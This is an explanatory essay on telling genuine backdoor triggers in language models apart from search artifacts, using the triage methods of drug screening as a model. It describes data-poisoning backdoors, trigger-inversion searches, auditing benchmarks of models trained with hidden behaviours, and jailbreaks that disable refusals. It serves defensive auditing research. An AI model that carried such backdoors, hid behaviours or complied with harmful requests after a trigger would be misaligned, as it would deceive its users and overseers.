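# How to tell genuine triggers in AI models from search artifacts, using methods from drug screening

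## How are triggers searched for, and why can the results mislead?

A trigger is an input, or a feature of an input, that makes an AI model switch to a behaviour it does not otherwise show. Someone may have trained the model to respond to it, or the model may have learned the link by accident in ordinary training. Developers and auditors look for triggers with automated searches, which try far more inputs than a person could and return unconfirmed candidates that seem to work. Some candidates reveal something the model is disposed to do, while others are search artifacts, which score well because of how the search ran or how the behaviour was measured. Chemists have the same problem when they screen large collections of compounds for new drugs, since most compounds that look active at first turn out not to be. Many of the tests they use to identify the active compounds have counterparts for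 AI models.

### Tokens, fine-tuning and backdoors

A language model takes in text and continues it. Before text reaches the model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The cuts may not follow meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a tokeniser that splits "deficiency" into "de" and "eficiency". The model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written p(y | x).

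Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as helpful answers or refusals. An attacker who can slip examples into either stage can plant a backdoor, a deliberately trained link between a trigger and a behaviour, called the payload.

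*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless backdoor. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a half-way checkpoint and mixed in examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then measured how often it switched with the trigger, how often it kept to its language without the trigger, and how often it kept to its language after a string that only resembled the trigger. A precise backdoor scores high on all three. In their largest experiment, where the trigger made the model produce gibberish, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor in every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A backdoored model behaves normally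 on prompts that lack the trigger, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes an attacker who chooses a trigger t and a rule g for inserting it into a prompt x, then trains the model to answer the altered prompt g(x, t) with a chosen response y*. The trigger can be a word, a random string, a writing style, or a sentence pattern. A search that tries only short strings will never find a trigger that is a writing style.

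A backdoor can also use the same components as the model's normal behavior. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with language-switching triggers planted during pretraining. They located the attention heads the triggers rely on, which are components that carry information from one token position to another. Of the ten heads that mattered most to the triggers, between three and six were also among the top ten for setting the output language in normal use. German output can therefore arise in much the same way with or without a backdoor, so seeing it tells an auditor little about whether a backdoor caused it.

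### Searches that start from a payload

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before a malicious user does. Much of it is now automated, and how the search works depends largely on whether the searcher already suspects a particular payload. If so, the task is trigger inversion, which means working back from the suspected payload to the input that produces it.

Suppose auditors suspect that some phrase makes a model answer in German. They fix a German sentence y as the target, collect a set X of varied prompts, and look for a short string of tokens t that makes y likely after all of them. In symbols, they choose t to minimise

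L(t) = average over x in X of −log p(y | x, t).

The term −log p is zero when the model is certain to produce y, and it grows as y becomes less likely. Averaging over prompts rules out strings that work in only one context.

Trying every string is hopeless. Li, Yang and colleagues put the number of possible triggers of k tokens at about 30,000^k, which for three tokens is already 27 trillion. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, gave an early way round this. Inside the model each token is a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient of L shows how L would respond to a small change in those numbers. The search starts from filler, such as "the" repeated, and one iteration runs as follows:

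1. Attach the current string to a batch of prompts and compute L.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the embedding e of one token in the string.
3. For every token in the vocabulary, with embedding e′, estimate the effect of swapping it in as (e′ − e) · ∇L. A single gradient ranks the whole vocabulary.
4. Run the model on the few best-ranked swaps, because the estimate is only rough for a change as large as a whole token, and keep whichever gives the lowest L.

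The search then moves to the next position and the next batch, and continues until the string stops changing. Wallace and colleagues found three words that cut a film-review sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though nobody had planted a backdoor in it.

Li, Yang and colleagues had to stop their search from returning ordinary sentiment words. A word such as "magnificent" pushes a model towards the answer "positive" for a legitimate reason, so finding it reveals nothing about tampering. They barred the worst of these words and penalised candidates that resemble ordinary positive reviews in the model's internal activations. Even so, in five models with the planted phrase "Tell me seriously", the word "seriously" was always among the top five single tokens but never came first. Words such as "relief" and "honest" ranked above it.

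Strings from a gradient search often read as gibberish. An alternative is to train a second model, an investigator, to write prompts in plain language. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, first collected prompts and the target model's responses, then fine-tuned the investigator to produce each prompt from its response. Next, they had it propose several prompts x for a desired response y and trained it to prefer those with a higher log p(y | x). In some runs, the investigator settled on a single strategy, asking the model to repeat the desired text. These prompts scored very well but showed only that the model can repeat text. The researchers got more variety by penalising, in each new round, the prompts that earlier rounds had favoured.

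In a test on 4,096 texts whose original prompts they had on record, they counted a search as successful if it found a "potentially distinct" prompt that scored at least as well as the original. This is a sensible criterion for finding out whether a behaviour is reachable at all. An auditor who wants to know what triggers the behaviour in practice needs more, because the search returns some input that works, which may not be the one that triggers the behaviour in practice.

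Many payloads have no fixed wording. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes a model that answers the question correctly and then drifts into an advertisement for an invented product, often a new one that fits the question. No single sentence y captures that behaviour, so a judge has to decide whether an output counts. The judge can be a person, a rule or, most often, another model. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues used such a judge for open-ended behaviours. They also added one to their search for prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests, because the target string there was only a compliant opening line, which a model can produce without going on to say anything harmful.

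A search can reliably produce the payload without revealing the trigger. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) searched for steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that produce the payload when added to the model's internal activations. They then tried to identify the concept each vector represented. This worked on toy models, such as one that refused to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. They also tested a model that had learned from made-up documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They found vectors that produced the banana warning, but none had a recognisable connection with peanuts.

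### Searches that start from neither

Without a suspected payload, the searcher has no y to put into the formula and must decide what would count as a finding. The simplest approach is to sample many prompts and read the answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of this on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent questioned each model and ended with ten guesses about what was hidden. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of its runs included a correct guess. The share rose to 58.0% when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned every prompt with its output. It was 30.9% when another tool gave the agent the 50 transcripts that a separate auditing system had rated most concerning and bizarre, so a high rating for strangeness was not a very useful guide.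 A run that counts as a success in this benchmark could still include nine wrong guesses, and a real auditor would have no answer key to pick out the right one.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start instead from the fact that models memorise part of their training data, including poisoned examples. Their scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and records what it writes under 510 different sampling settings. It then picks out fragments that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers. It scores each candidate on three signs the team had observed in backdoored models: the trigger's tokens receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes less likely. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on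 a set of prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its output enough.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed phrase as payload and none of 13 clean models. That is a strong result for a method that starts with neither the trigger nor the payload. The last step does require some idea of the payload, because the team used one measure of change for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. For one of the models trained to write insecure code, the scanner returned a string that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code but did not resemble the planted trigger.

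A search can also look for the payload first. BAIT, a method from the TrojAI programme, treats each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a planted sentence and checks whether the model predicts the tokens after it with unusual certainty. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT perfectly separated backdoored language models from clean ones in the programme's test round. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that, on their own models, BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the true payload, and that it needed a judge model to pick out the suspicious strings.

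### What the objectives leave out

All these methods keep an input because the output appeared or changed. In the German example, L(t) is low if t is the planted trigger, but it is also low if t is a request for the German sentence, a line of German text that the sentence naturally follows, or a jumble of tokens that happens to make the sentence likely given this model's parameters. No term in L separates these cases. Blacklists, fluency terms and repetition penalties help, but each removes a kind of unwanted result that somebody had already noticed. The attention term in Bullwinkel and colleagues' score comes closest to checking how the output arises, but it still let through a string unlike the planted trigger.

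The problem remains even when the model has a real backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes two backdoored models that gave harmful responses to other trigger words as well as to the planted ones. An auditor who found one of these other words would be right that something was wrong with the model but mistaken about which trigger the attacker had planted.

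Reese and colleagues write that false positives were "a major issue" throughout the TrojAI programme. Some were plain classification errors. Others were hard to tell from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone optimises to make a finished model fail and whose effect is much like that of a backdoor trigger. The organisers tried to limit the confusion by making their test models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could, but the competing teams still had to build filters for false alarms. A low loss is therefore a reason to investigate a candidate further, but it does not show that the candidate is a genuine trigger, one whose effect comes from the disposition that the auditor takes it to reveal.

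A drug screen has the same structure. Chemists test each compound in a library with an assay, which turns the compound's effect into a measurable signal, and they call the compound a hit if its signal passes a set threshold. But a compound can also raise the signal by interfering with the assay itself. The problem is worse in models because a gradient search or an investigator uses the scores of previous candidates to build each new one, whereas a first drug screen usually works through an existing collection. If the judge or the prompt set has a weakness, the search will tend to move towards it.

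| Drug screen | Trigger search | In the German example |
|---|---|---|
| Compound | Candidate trigger | A short string of tokens |
| Assay | Judge and prompt set | A language detector, run on the answers to varied prompts |
| Library | Search space | All strings up to a chosen length |
| Hit | Candidate above threshold | A string after which the model switches to German more often than a set rate |

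## How does a drug screen separate real hits from false ones?

Chemists put the hits from a first screen through further tests, and most hits fail at least one of them. *A Cell-Free Fluorometric High-Throughput Screen for Inhibitors of Rtt109-Catalyzed Histone Acetylation* (Dahlin, Sinville and colleagues, 2013) describes the whole process for one screen. The team wanted compounds that block Rtt109, an enzyme that fungi need when they copy and repair their DNA. Humans have no enzyme with a similar sequence, so a compound that blocks Rtt109 might treat fungal infections without doing the patient much harm. The team tested 225,703 compounds, found 1,587 hits and ended with three confirmed inhibitors.

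### What the screen measured

The enzyme Rtt109 moves a small chemical unit, the acetyl group, from a carrier called acetyl-CoA to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. The used carrier, CoA, ends in a thiol, a sulphur atom bonded to a hydrogen atom. Counting acetyl groups on histones is impractical for hundreds of thousands of samples, so the team measured the CoA with a probe that becomes fluorescent when it reacts with thiols. A bright well meant the enzyme had been working, and a dim one suggested the compound had blocked it.

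A well can also be dim when the enzyme is working normally. The compound may absorb the fluorescent light, react with the CoA before the probe does, or react with the probe itself. Each of these lowers the reading just as a real inhibitor would.

Each plate held 320 compounds, one per well, each at 10 micromolar. Control wells on the same plate, some with no compound and some with no proteins, set the readings for 0% and 100% inhibition. A compound counted as a hit if its inhibition was more than three standard deviations above the average. If the readings of inactive compounds followed a normal distribution, roughly 300 of them would pass that threshold by chance in a library of this size. The team set the threshold so high because inhibition drifted by about one standard deviation from the top row of a plate to the bottom, possibly because of how the plates sat in the oven.

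This assay was good by the usual standards. Its average Z′, a score for how cleanly the controls separate, was 0.71, above the customary pass mark of 0.5. A test set of 1,280 compounds gave similar results on different days. But these checks don't rule out compounds that reliably dim the signal for the wrong reason.

### From 1,587 hits to three

The cheapest test needed only a computer. The team searched the hits for structural alerts, which are chemical features that have caused false signals before. Some were specific to this assay, such as thiols, which react with the probe. Others came from a published list of suspect structures known as PAINS (pan-assay interference compounds). PAINS made up 6% of the library but 24% of the hits. The filters removed about half of the hits, leaving roughly 800, although such alerts also flag some good compounds.

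The team next ran a counter-screen, a test in which false hits should still look active and true hits should not. They repeated the assay without proteins and added ready-made CoA in amounts that matched an uninhibited reaction and a half-inhibited one. These wells contained no enzyme to block, so any compound that dimmed them had to be interfering with the CoA, the probe or the light. The team dropped most compounds that interfered with more than half of the signal and judged borderline cases individually. They accepted that they could lose some real inhibitors this way, since a compound can both disturb the readout and block the enzyme.

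The team then ran a dose-response test on the remaining compounds at eight concentrations, from 40 nanomolar to 125 micromolar. A real inhibitor should block more of the enzyme as the dose rises, usually along an S-shaped curve. Chemists summarise the curve by its IC50, the concentration that gives half-maximal inhibition. The team expected few real inhibitors and did not want to lose any, so they dropped only compounds that showed no response to dose. This lenient rule still removed more than half of the remaining compounds. It could not remove every false hit, because interference usually grows with the dose too.

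All these samples came from the screening library, where compounds are stored in solvent and can break down. A trace impurity can also produce an effect that chemists mistakenly attribute to the compound. Dahlin and Walters (2014), in *The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage*, add that suppliers' samples often do not have the structure on the label. The Rtt109 team therefore bought fresh powder of every remaining compound and measured new dose-response curves at twelve concentrations. About half of the fresh samples had a measurable IC50, typically between 5 and 25 micromolar, and nearly all of these passed the counter-screen again.

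The team chose 54 of them for an orthogonal assay, which measures the same effect by a different method. This assay used antibodies that bind to acetylated histones, so it measured the enzyme's product and did not depend on CoA or the probe. Only six of the 54 clearly reduced acetylation. The other 48 had passed every earlier test, and some had low-micromolar IC50 values that would have looked convincing in a publication.

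A second orthogonal assay used acetyl-CoA with a radioactive acetyl group, so the radioactivity on the histones showed how much the enzyme had transferred. It confirmed three of the six. The team had left the reagent DTT out of the screen because it interferes with the probe, but this assay contained it. DTT has thiols of its own that react with reactive compounds, so a compound that worked by attacking the enzyme's thiols would have lost much of its effect. Dahlin and colleagues do not say whether this is why the other three failed.

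They describe one of the confirmed compounds in detail, including checks for two further problems. The first was redox activity. Some compounds generate hydrogen peroxide in the assay liquid, which can damage proteins. A dye test found no peroxide. The second was aggregation, in which molecules clump together and disable proteins. The compound showed little sign of it. Its IC50 was 19 micromolar in the original assay and 4 micromolar in the radioactive one.

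The team confirmed three inhibitors, but the library may have contained more. The team concedes that its filters and counter-screen may have been too strict at some stages. It also suggests that running the antibody assay earlier might have been more economical and made some of the counter-screening unnecessary.

### Aggregation and the detergent test

Some compounds dissolve poorly and form tiny particles. Proteins stick to these particles and partly unfold, which stops enzymes from working. The compound doesn't need to fit a particular enzyme to do this, so it can look active in many unrelated screens. McGovern (2002) examined 15 molecules that had each looked like an inhibitor of a particular target, and found that all 15 inhibited several unrelated enzymes. They also inhibited the enzyme β-lactamase more strongly, in some cases more than 50 times more, when they were left to mix with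 it before the reaction started. A well-studied conventional inhibitor of β-lactamase showed no such change.

A little detergent breaks up the particles, so chemists run the assay with and without it. If a compound's effect disappears when detergent is present, the compound was probably acting as an aggregate.

The Rtt109 team started their screen without detergent. About a third of the way through the library, the number of hits and their structures made them suspect aggregation, so they added 0.01% of a common detergent for the rest. The screen therefore has two parts:

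| | Without detergent | With detergent |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds tested | 82,861 | 142,842 |
| Standard deviation of inhibition | 14 points | 9 points |
| Threshold for a hit | 42.9% inhibition | 26.4% inhibition |
| Hits | 667 (0.80%) | 920 (0.64%) |
| Compounds with at least 50% inhibition | 513 (0.62%) | 251 (0.18%) |

The two hit rates look similar only because the threshold depended on the spread of the readings, which was wider without detergent. At a fixed threshold of 50% inhibition, the hit rate was about three and a half times as high without detergent as with it.

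Aggregation would produce this pattern, but the comparison is not controlled, because the two runs tested different compounds. The first part of the library may have contained more troublesome chemicals, and the batches of protein may also have differed. Dahlin and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause. However, they had also run the same 1,280-compound test set under both conditions, and its most active compounds generally inhibited the enzyme less when detergent was present. That supports the aggregation explanation, although the set is small and the two conditions were tested at different stages of the project.

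*A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* reports an experiment in which chemists tested 70,563 molecules against β-lactamase with and without detergent. Of the 1,274 inhibitors they found, 1,204 (95%) were clearly sensitive to detergent. The researchers bought 31 of the library's molecules separately and retested them, and 29 behaved as predicted from the screen. A follow-up, *Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008), examined how the other 70 inhibitors worked. Twenty-five were potent β-lactams, a chemical family that includes penicillin and is known to act on this enzyme. Another twelve were promiscuous compounds that form chemical bonds with proteins. Aggregators therefore outnumbered the β-lactams by almost fifty to one. The 95% figure comes from one enzyme and one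 library, so it is a poor guide to the rate in other screens.

In the same β-lactamase experiment, aggregators tended to have unusually steep dose-response curves. The link was not absolute, so a steep curve is a reason to run the detergent test but cannot replace it.

### Two kinds of false hit

An aggregator does stop the enzyme, whereas a compound that absorbs the probe's light leaves the enzyme untouched. *Nuisance compounds in cellular assays* (Dahlin, Auld and colleagues, 2021) bases its classification on this difference, reserving the word "artifact" for a compound that disturbs the measurement without changing the biology. A compound that changes the biology by an unwanted route is another kind of nuisance, and according to the paper it can still be a true positive in the assay. In the German example from the previous section, a string that causes an error in the language detector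 would be an artifact in this narrow sense. A plain request for a German sentence does change the model's output, but by a route that reveals nothing about a backdoor.

The two kinds of false hit need different tests. Chemists can detect a compound that only disturbs the readout by measuring the enzyme's activity another way. This does not work for an aggregator, because any sound measurement will show that the enzyme really has stopped working. To catch an aggregator, chemists have to change the conditions, as in the detergent test, or try the compound on targets it should not affect.

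One compound can also do both. *PAINS in the Assay* (Dahlin, Nissink and colleagues, 2015) re-examined five families of false hits from the Rtt109 screen. In the counter-screen without enzyme, these compounds gave dose-response curves almost identical to their original ones. Chemical analysis showed that most of them had bonded to the thiol on CoA, which interfered with the measurement by leaving less thiol for the probe to detect.

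But the same compounds also reduced histone acetylation in the antibody assay at 125 micromolar, and most of them blocked Rtt109 at low micromolar concentrations in the radioactive assay. An orthogonal assay alone would therefore have confirmed them as hits. The compounds were reacting with thiols on proteins, just as they had with the thiol on CoA. They inhibited two related enzymes, one from humans and one from yeast, at similar concentrations, and they bonded to an unrelated protein. When the researchers added DTT, inhibition typically fell below 20% even at 125 micromolar. The compounds did inhibit Rtt109, but they would have been of little use as drugs because they reacted with thiols indiscriminately.

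Even a compound that chemists use as a reference can be doubtful. The Rtt109 team had used garcinol, a natural product already reported to block related enzymes, to show that their assay could find a real inhibitor. Garcinol passed both orthogonal assays and showed only slight signs of aggregation at 10 micromolar. Dahlin, Nelson and colleagues (2017), in *Assay interference and off-target liabilities of reported histone acetyltransferase inhibitors*, later retested garcinol and 22 other published inhibitors of this class of enzyme, which other laboratories were buying and using as research tools. They checked whether each compound disturbed an unrelated protein, and 15 of the 23 did, including garcinol, which showed a pattern that aggregation usually causes. This test used a much higher concentration, 400 micromolar, so garcinol may interfere only at high concentrations.

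### How the order and the losses vary

Most screens use the same kinds of test, though not always in the same order. *From Screening Hit to Evidence*, a guide from Rockefeller University's drug-screening centre, recommends first repeating the original assay, preferably with a fresh sample, and then running dose-response curves, counter-screens and orthogonal assays, in that order. It also recommends designing each counter-screen to test a specific alternative explanation for the signal, and thinking of those explanations before the screen begins. Dahlin and Walters usually start with statistics and structural filters, and they write that the order depends on the target, the library, the budget and the available expertise. Whatever the order, money and time are limited, so screeners run cheap tests on the many early hits and keep expensive ones for the few that survive.

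*Discovery of small molecule inhibitors that effectively disrupt IQGAP1-Cdc42 interaction* (Sayedyahossein, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a screen for compounds that separate IQGAP1 and Cdc42, two proteins that bind to each other and help cancer cells spread. The team tagged each protein and used labelled antibodies that give off a signal when the tags are close together. They tested about 78,500 compounds this way. When they repeated the assay on 439 of these, only 198 (45%) worked again. For their counter-screens, they put both tags on a single protein. The tags then stay together even if the binding is disrupted, so a compound that still weakens the signal should be interfering with the tags or the antibodies. This identified 99 false positives. The team then chose 44 compounds for an orthogonal test in material from broken-up human cells, and four of them substantially reduced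 the binding.

Two of those four had been active in one of the counter-screens. The protein carrying both tags in that test was the target, Cdc42, and a separate measurement showed that both compounds bind to it. A rule against any activity in a counter-screen would have rejected them for binding the target. This case shows why the target should be left out of a counter-screen, which *Identification of Compounds That Interfere with High‐Throughput Screening Assay Technologies* (David, Walsh and colleagues, 2019) defines as a test that contains every component of the assay except the target protein.

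In a screen against *Trypanosoma cruzi*, the parasite that causes Chagas' disease, most of the discarded hits were lost because of the measurement technology. *Identification of Novel Trypanosoma cruzi Proteasome Inhibitors* (Zmuda, Sastry and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for compounds that block the parasite's proteasome, the machinery that breaks down its unwanted proteins. In the assay, the proteasome releases a chemical that a second enzyme, luciferase, turns into light, so a compound that blocks luciferase looks like one that blocks the proteasome. Of 18,098 compounds, 372 were hits, and 180 of those remained after a repeat and a counter-screen with luciferase alone, both at a single concentration. The team then tested these 180 over a range of concentrations. In the main assay 163 were active, but only 39 of these were completely inactive in the counter-screen. The other 124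 interfered to some degree, even though they had passed the single-concentration counter-screen.

Before the main screen, Zmuda and colleagues also measured what their counter-screen could miss by running both assays on 1,027 compounds known to cause various problems. The counter-screen caught 33 of the 37 false hits that disrupt the light-producing system and 11 of the 17 that inhibit luciferase. It caught only 4 of 30 redox-active hits and 1 of 34 that bind to DNA. These misses did not surprise the team, which had designed the counter-screen to detect interference with the light signal. A clean result in this counter-screen is therefore weak evidence that a compound isn't redox-active.

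| | Rtt109 | IQGAP1–Cdc42 | *T. cruzi* proteasome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds tested | 225,703 | about 78,500 | 18,098 |
| Initial hits | 1,587 (0.70%) | 439 (0.56%) | 372 (2.1%) |
| Candidates for an orthogonal assay | 54 | 44 | 39 |
| Passed the first orthogonal assay | 6 | 4 | not reported |

The initial hit rates are not strictly comparable, because the IQGAP1 team had removed compounds with suspect structures before counting its 439 hits and the other two teams had not. The later figures are more comparable. In the two completed screens, 11% of the Rtt109 candidates and 9% of the IQGAP1 candidates passed their first orthogonal assay, though all of them had passed the earlier tests. At a similar rate, about four of the 39 proteasome candidates would pass, but two screens are too few to forecast this with much confidence.

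## What makes a trigger genuine?

Suppose a search finds a string, and the model answers in German on 95 of 100 prompts when the string is added. Whether the string is a genuine trigger depends on what the auditor wants to conclude from it. It may be strong evidence that anyone who knows the string can switch the model's language without being evidence that someone tampered with the model. Auditors use candidate triggers to support at least four claims, and a candidate can support one without supporting the rest.

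| Claim | What would refute it | What would not refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Implantation: someone trained this trigger into the model | The candidate works just as well on a version of the model that never saw the suspect training data | Nobody can say why an attacker would choose this string |
| Use: the model shows the behaviour under conditions it will meet in use | The behaviour stays below an agreed rate on prompts that represent that use | The behaviour fails to appear on a few prompts |
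| Reachability: some input makes this model do this | For a named input, the behaviour does not recur when someone runs the input again | A search finds nothing |
| Output: what the model produced really was the behaviour | A closer reading or a sounder test of the output shows something else | The candidate looks strange |

The output claim comes first in practice, because a string that never produced German can't support any other conclusion about German. Reachability is the easiest of the other claims to establish, because one working input proves it. A failed search is only weak evidence against it, since a search covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

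To test whether a behaviour appears in realistic use, an auditor needs a sample of realistic prompts. If the behaviour never appears in 3,000 independent prompts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its rate in that kind of use is below about one in 1,000. This result is weak evidence about conditions missing from the sample, such as an attacker who knows the trigger. Whether someone implanted the trigger is a question about the model's history. Auditors often have no access to the training data, so they have to infer that history from the model's behaviour.

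### Dispositions and their mimics

Anyone who makes the implantation claim or the use claim attributes a disposition to the model, a standing tendency to respond in a certain way to certain conditions. Philosophers' usual example of a disposition is fragility. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) states and then rejects the simplest account, which is that a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s. A trigger search applies much the same rule when it keeps every input that is followed by the payload.

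Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, had already described a counterexample. A gold chalice is too sturdy to break in a fall, but an angel has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it. The chalice would break if dropped, yet it isn't fragile. Johnston calls this mimicking. It happens when something outside both the object and the test conditions causes the response.

He also describes masking, in which something hides a disposition that a thing still has. For example, a fragile glass with packing inside would survive a knock. Similarly, a filter that blocks German text would hide a German backdoor without removing it, so a candidate that produces nothing may still be the planted trigger.

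The banana warnings that andrq, Hua and colleagues studied show what a mimic looks like in a model. Take the claim that a mention of a peanut allergy makes their model warn against bananas. The warning could arise in three ways:

1. A user mentions a peanut allergy and asks which fruit to pack for lunch. The model warns against bananas because of the made-up documents in its training.
2. A user asks for a one-line notice telling people to avoid bananas. Almost any model that follows instructions would write it, including one that never saw the documents.
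3. A researcher adds a steering vector to the model's activations, and the warning appears.

The request for a notice is a mimic because it forces the right output without the peanut allergy, on which the behaviour was supposed to depend. The steering vector is even more like Johnston's angel, because it comes from outside both the model and the prompt.

This model does have the disposition, so an auditor who relied on the notice or the vector would reach a true conclusion for a bad reason. The same evidence would have led the auditor to the same conclusion about a clean model. Johnston also allows for this kind of case, with the example of a deranged angel who smashes a fragile object, where its fragility plays no part in the breaking.

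Johnston's definition doesn't quite cover the request for a notice, because nothing outside the model and the prompt contributes to the result. One of Lewis's examples fits better. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it, and a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish's structure helps cause the breaking by producing the sound. But the dish does not break by the "direct and standard process" by which fragile things usually break, and Lewis thinks calling it fragile would be misleading at best.

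Lewis then gives a case in which the process does not matter. HIV disables the body's defences and other pathogens kill the patient, yet everyone still calls HIV a lethal virus. He concludes that the concept of fragility includes a particular process, whereas the concept of a lethal virus requires only that the virus results in death.

Claims about triggers differ in the same way. For reachability, as for lethality, any route that produces the payload counts. For implantation, as for fragility, the payload has to come from a link that someone trained into the model. For the use claim, the route has to be one that will occur in real use. A candidate is genuine relative to a claim if it produces the payload by a route that counts under that claim. It is a search artifact relative to that claim if its score came from another route or from a mistake by the judge.

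Lewis also requires the cause of a disposition to lie in the thing itself. He imagines Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. Lewis argues that the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother. A chatbot is in Willie's position if its operator has given it hidden instructions to answer in German whenever a user types a certain word. That word is a trigger for the product, but the model's parameters contain no backdoor, and the same model would ignore the word without those instructions.

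Some philosophers reject these verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Choi holds that the styrofoam dish is disposed to break when struck with the man nearby, but not when struck in his absence. An auditor can accept either description if the claim states its conditions. The claim "this model answers in German after this string" can be true simply because the string asks for German, so it gives no reason to suspect a backdoor unless it adds that the string contains no such request.

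### Three hard cases

An ordinary instruction can look much like a trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models to test methods of finding triggers, point out that putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes a model respond in Spanish. They write that this "sort of is" a backdoor mechanistically, and that a model contains a near-infinite number of similar links. They exclude such cases because these aren't malicious, and conclude that nobody can defend a model against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do.

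Malice is a poor test, however, because a planted trigger can be harmless, like the backdoor that Souly and colleagues built to switch a model from English to German. A better test is whether the model's general obedience explains the output. "Respond Spanish:" names the output it produces, and a model that follows instructions should also obey "Respond French:" or a politer wording. The output, reachability and use claims are all true of "Respond Spanish:", but it is not evidence of implantation. If it also made a model write insecure code, obedience would not explain the code, and the auditor would have something to investigate.

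An unreadable string that works every time is harder to classify. A model might refuse dangerous requests in almost any wording but comply whenever a certain jumble of tokens follows the request. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, call the equivalent problem for dispositions an Achilles' heel. Their example, as Vetter (2011) retells it in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, is a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and with the right force. Nobody would call the block fragile, even though one kind of fall reliably breaks it.

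Their solution is to count cases, so an object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible ways of dropping it. For the model, the result depends on which cases the auditor counts. The model complies with a vanishingly small share of all the possible ways of making a dangerous request, but with nearly all requests that end in the jumble. The first proportion is relevant to the use claim, and the second to reachability.

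One objection in the encyclopedia's survey is that it is very hard to say what a proportion of cases means, because some cases should weigh more than others. Auditors face this difficulty whenever they choose a prompt set. Counting every possible string equally would make almost any trigger negligible, but users don't type strings at random. If someone posts the jumble on a popular forum, its share of real use goes up even though the model hasn't changed. Anyone making the use claim therefore has to specify the users as well as the model.

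Vetter points out that an object with a 1% chance of surviving any given drop is still fragile, even though no particular drop is certain to break it. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so a genuine trigger can also fail sometimes.

A string's reliability doesn't show that anyone planted it either. Hughes and colleagues ran a gradient search on models with a planted trigger that switched off refusals. The search never found that trigger, only generic jailbreaks, which are other inputs that get round a model's refusals. The jailbreaks worked, so they were evidence that the behaviour was reachable, but an auditor who presented one as the attacker's trigger would have been wrong.

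A trigger can also have broader effects than its designer intended. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to classify code as safe whenever a trigger word was present, and the word also made it classify things other than code as safe. The claim that the trigger was implanted still holds, because the training caused the wider effect whether or not anyone intended it, but the description of the payload needs correcting. An auditor who found the word while testing code would identify the trigger correctly but describe its effect too narrowly.

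The range of inputs that work can also be broad. In many of the team's models, the planted token was one of many that overcame the refusals. If the other tokens work only because of the poisoned training, they are evidence of tampering even though nobody chose them. "The suspect training made this input work" is therefore a weaker claim than "this is the input the attacker chose". Both claims are wrong if a clean copy of the model responds just as strongly to the input. If the clean copy doesn't respond, that supports the weaker claim but leaves the stronger one open.

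### The objection that adversarial inputs use real features

Research on image classifiers suggests that a candidate trigger labeled an artifact can still have meaning for the model and not just be noise from the search. A classifier can mistake a dog for a cat after changes to the picture that no person would notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes exploit patterns that help the classifier on ordinary pictures.

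They define a feature as a function f that gives each input x a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful when an opponent makes the worst small change δ to each input:

average of [the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Standard training rewards useful features regardless of robustness, so the classifier learns both robust and non-robust features.

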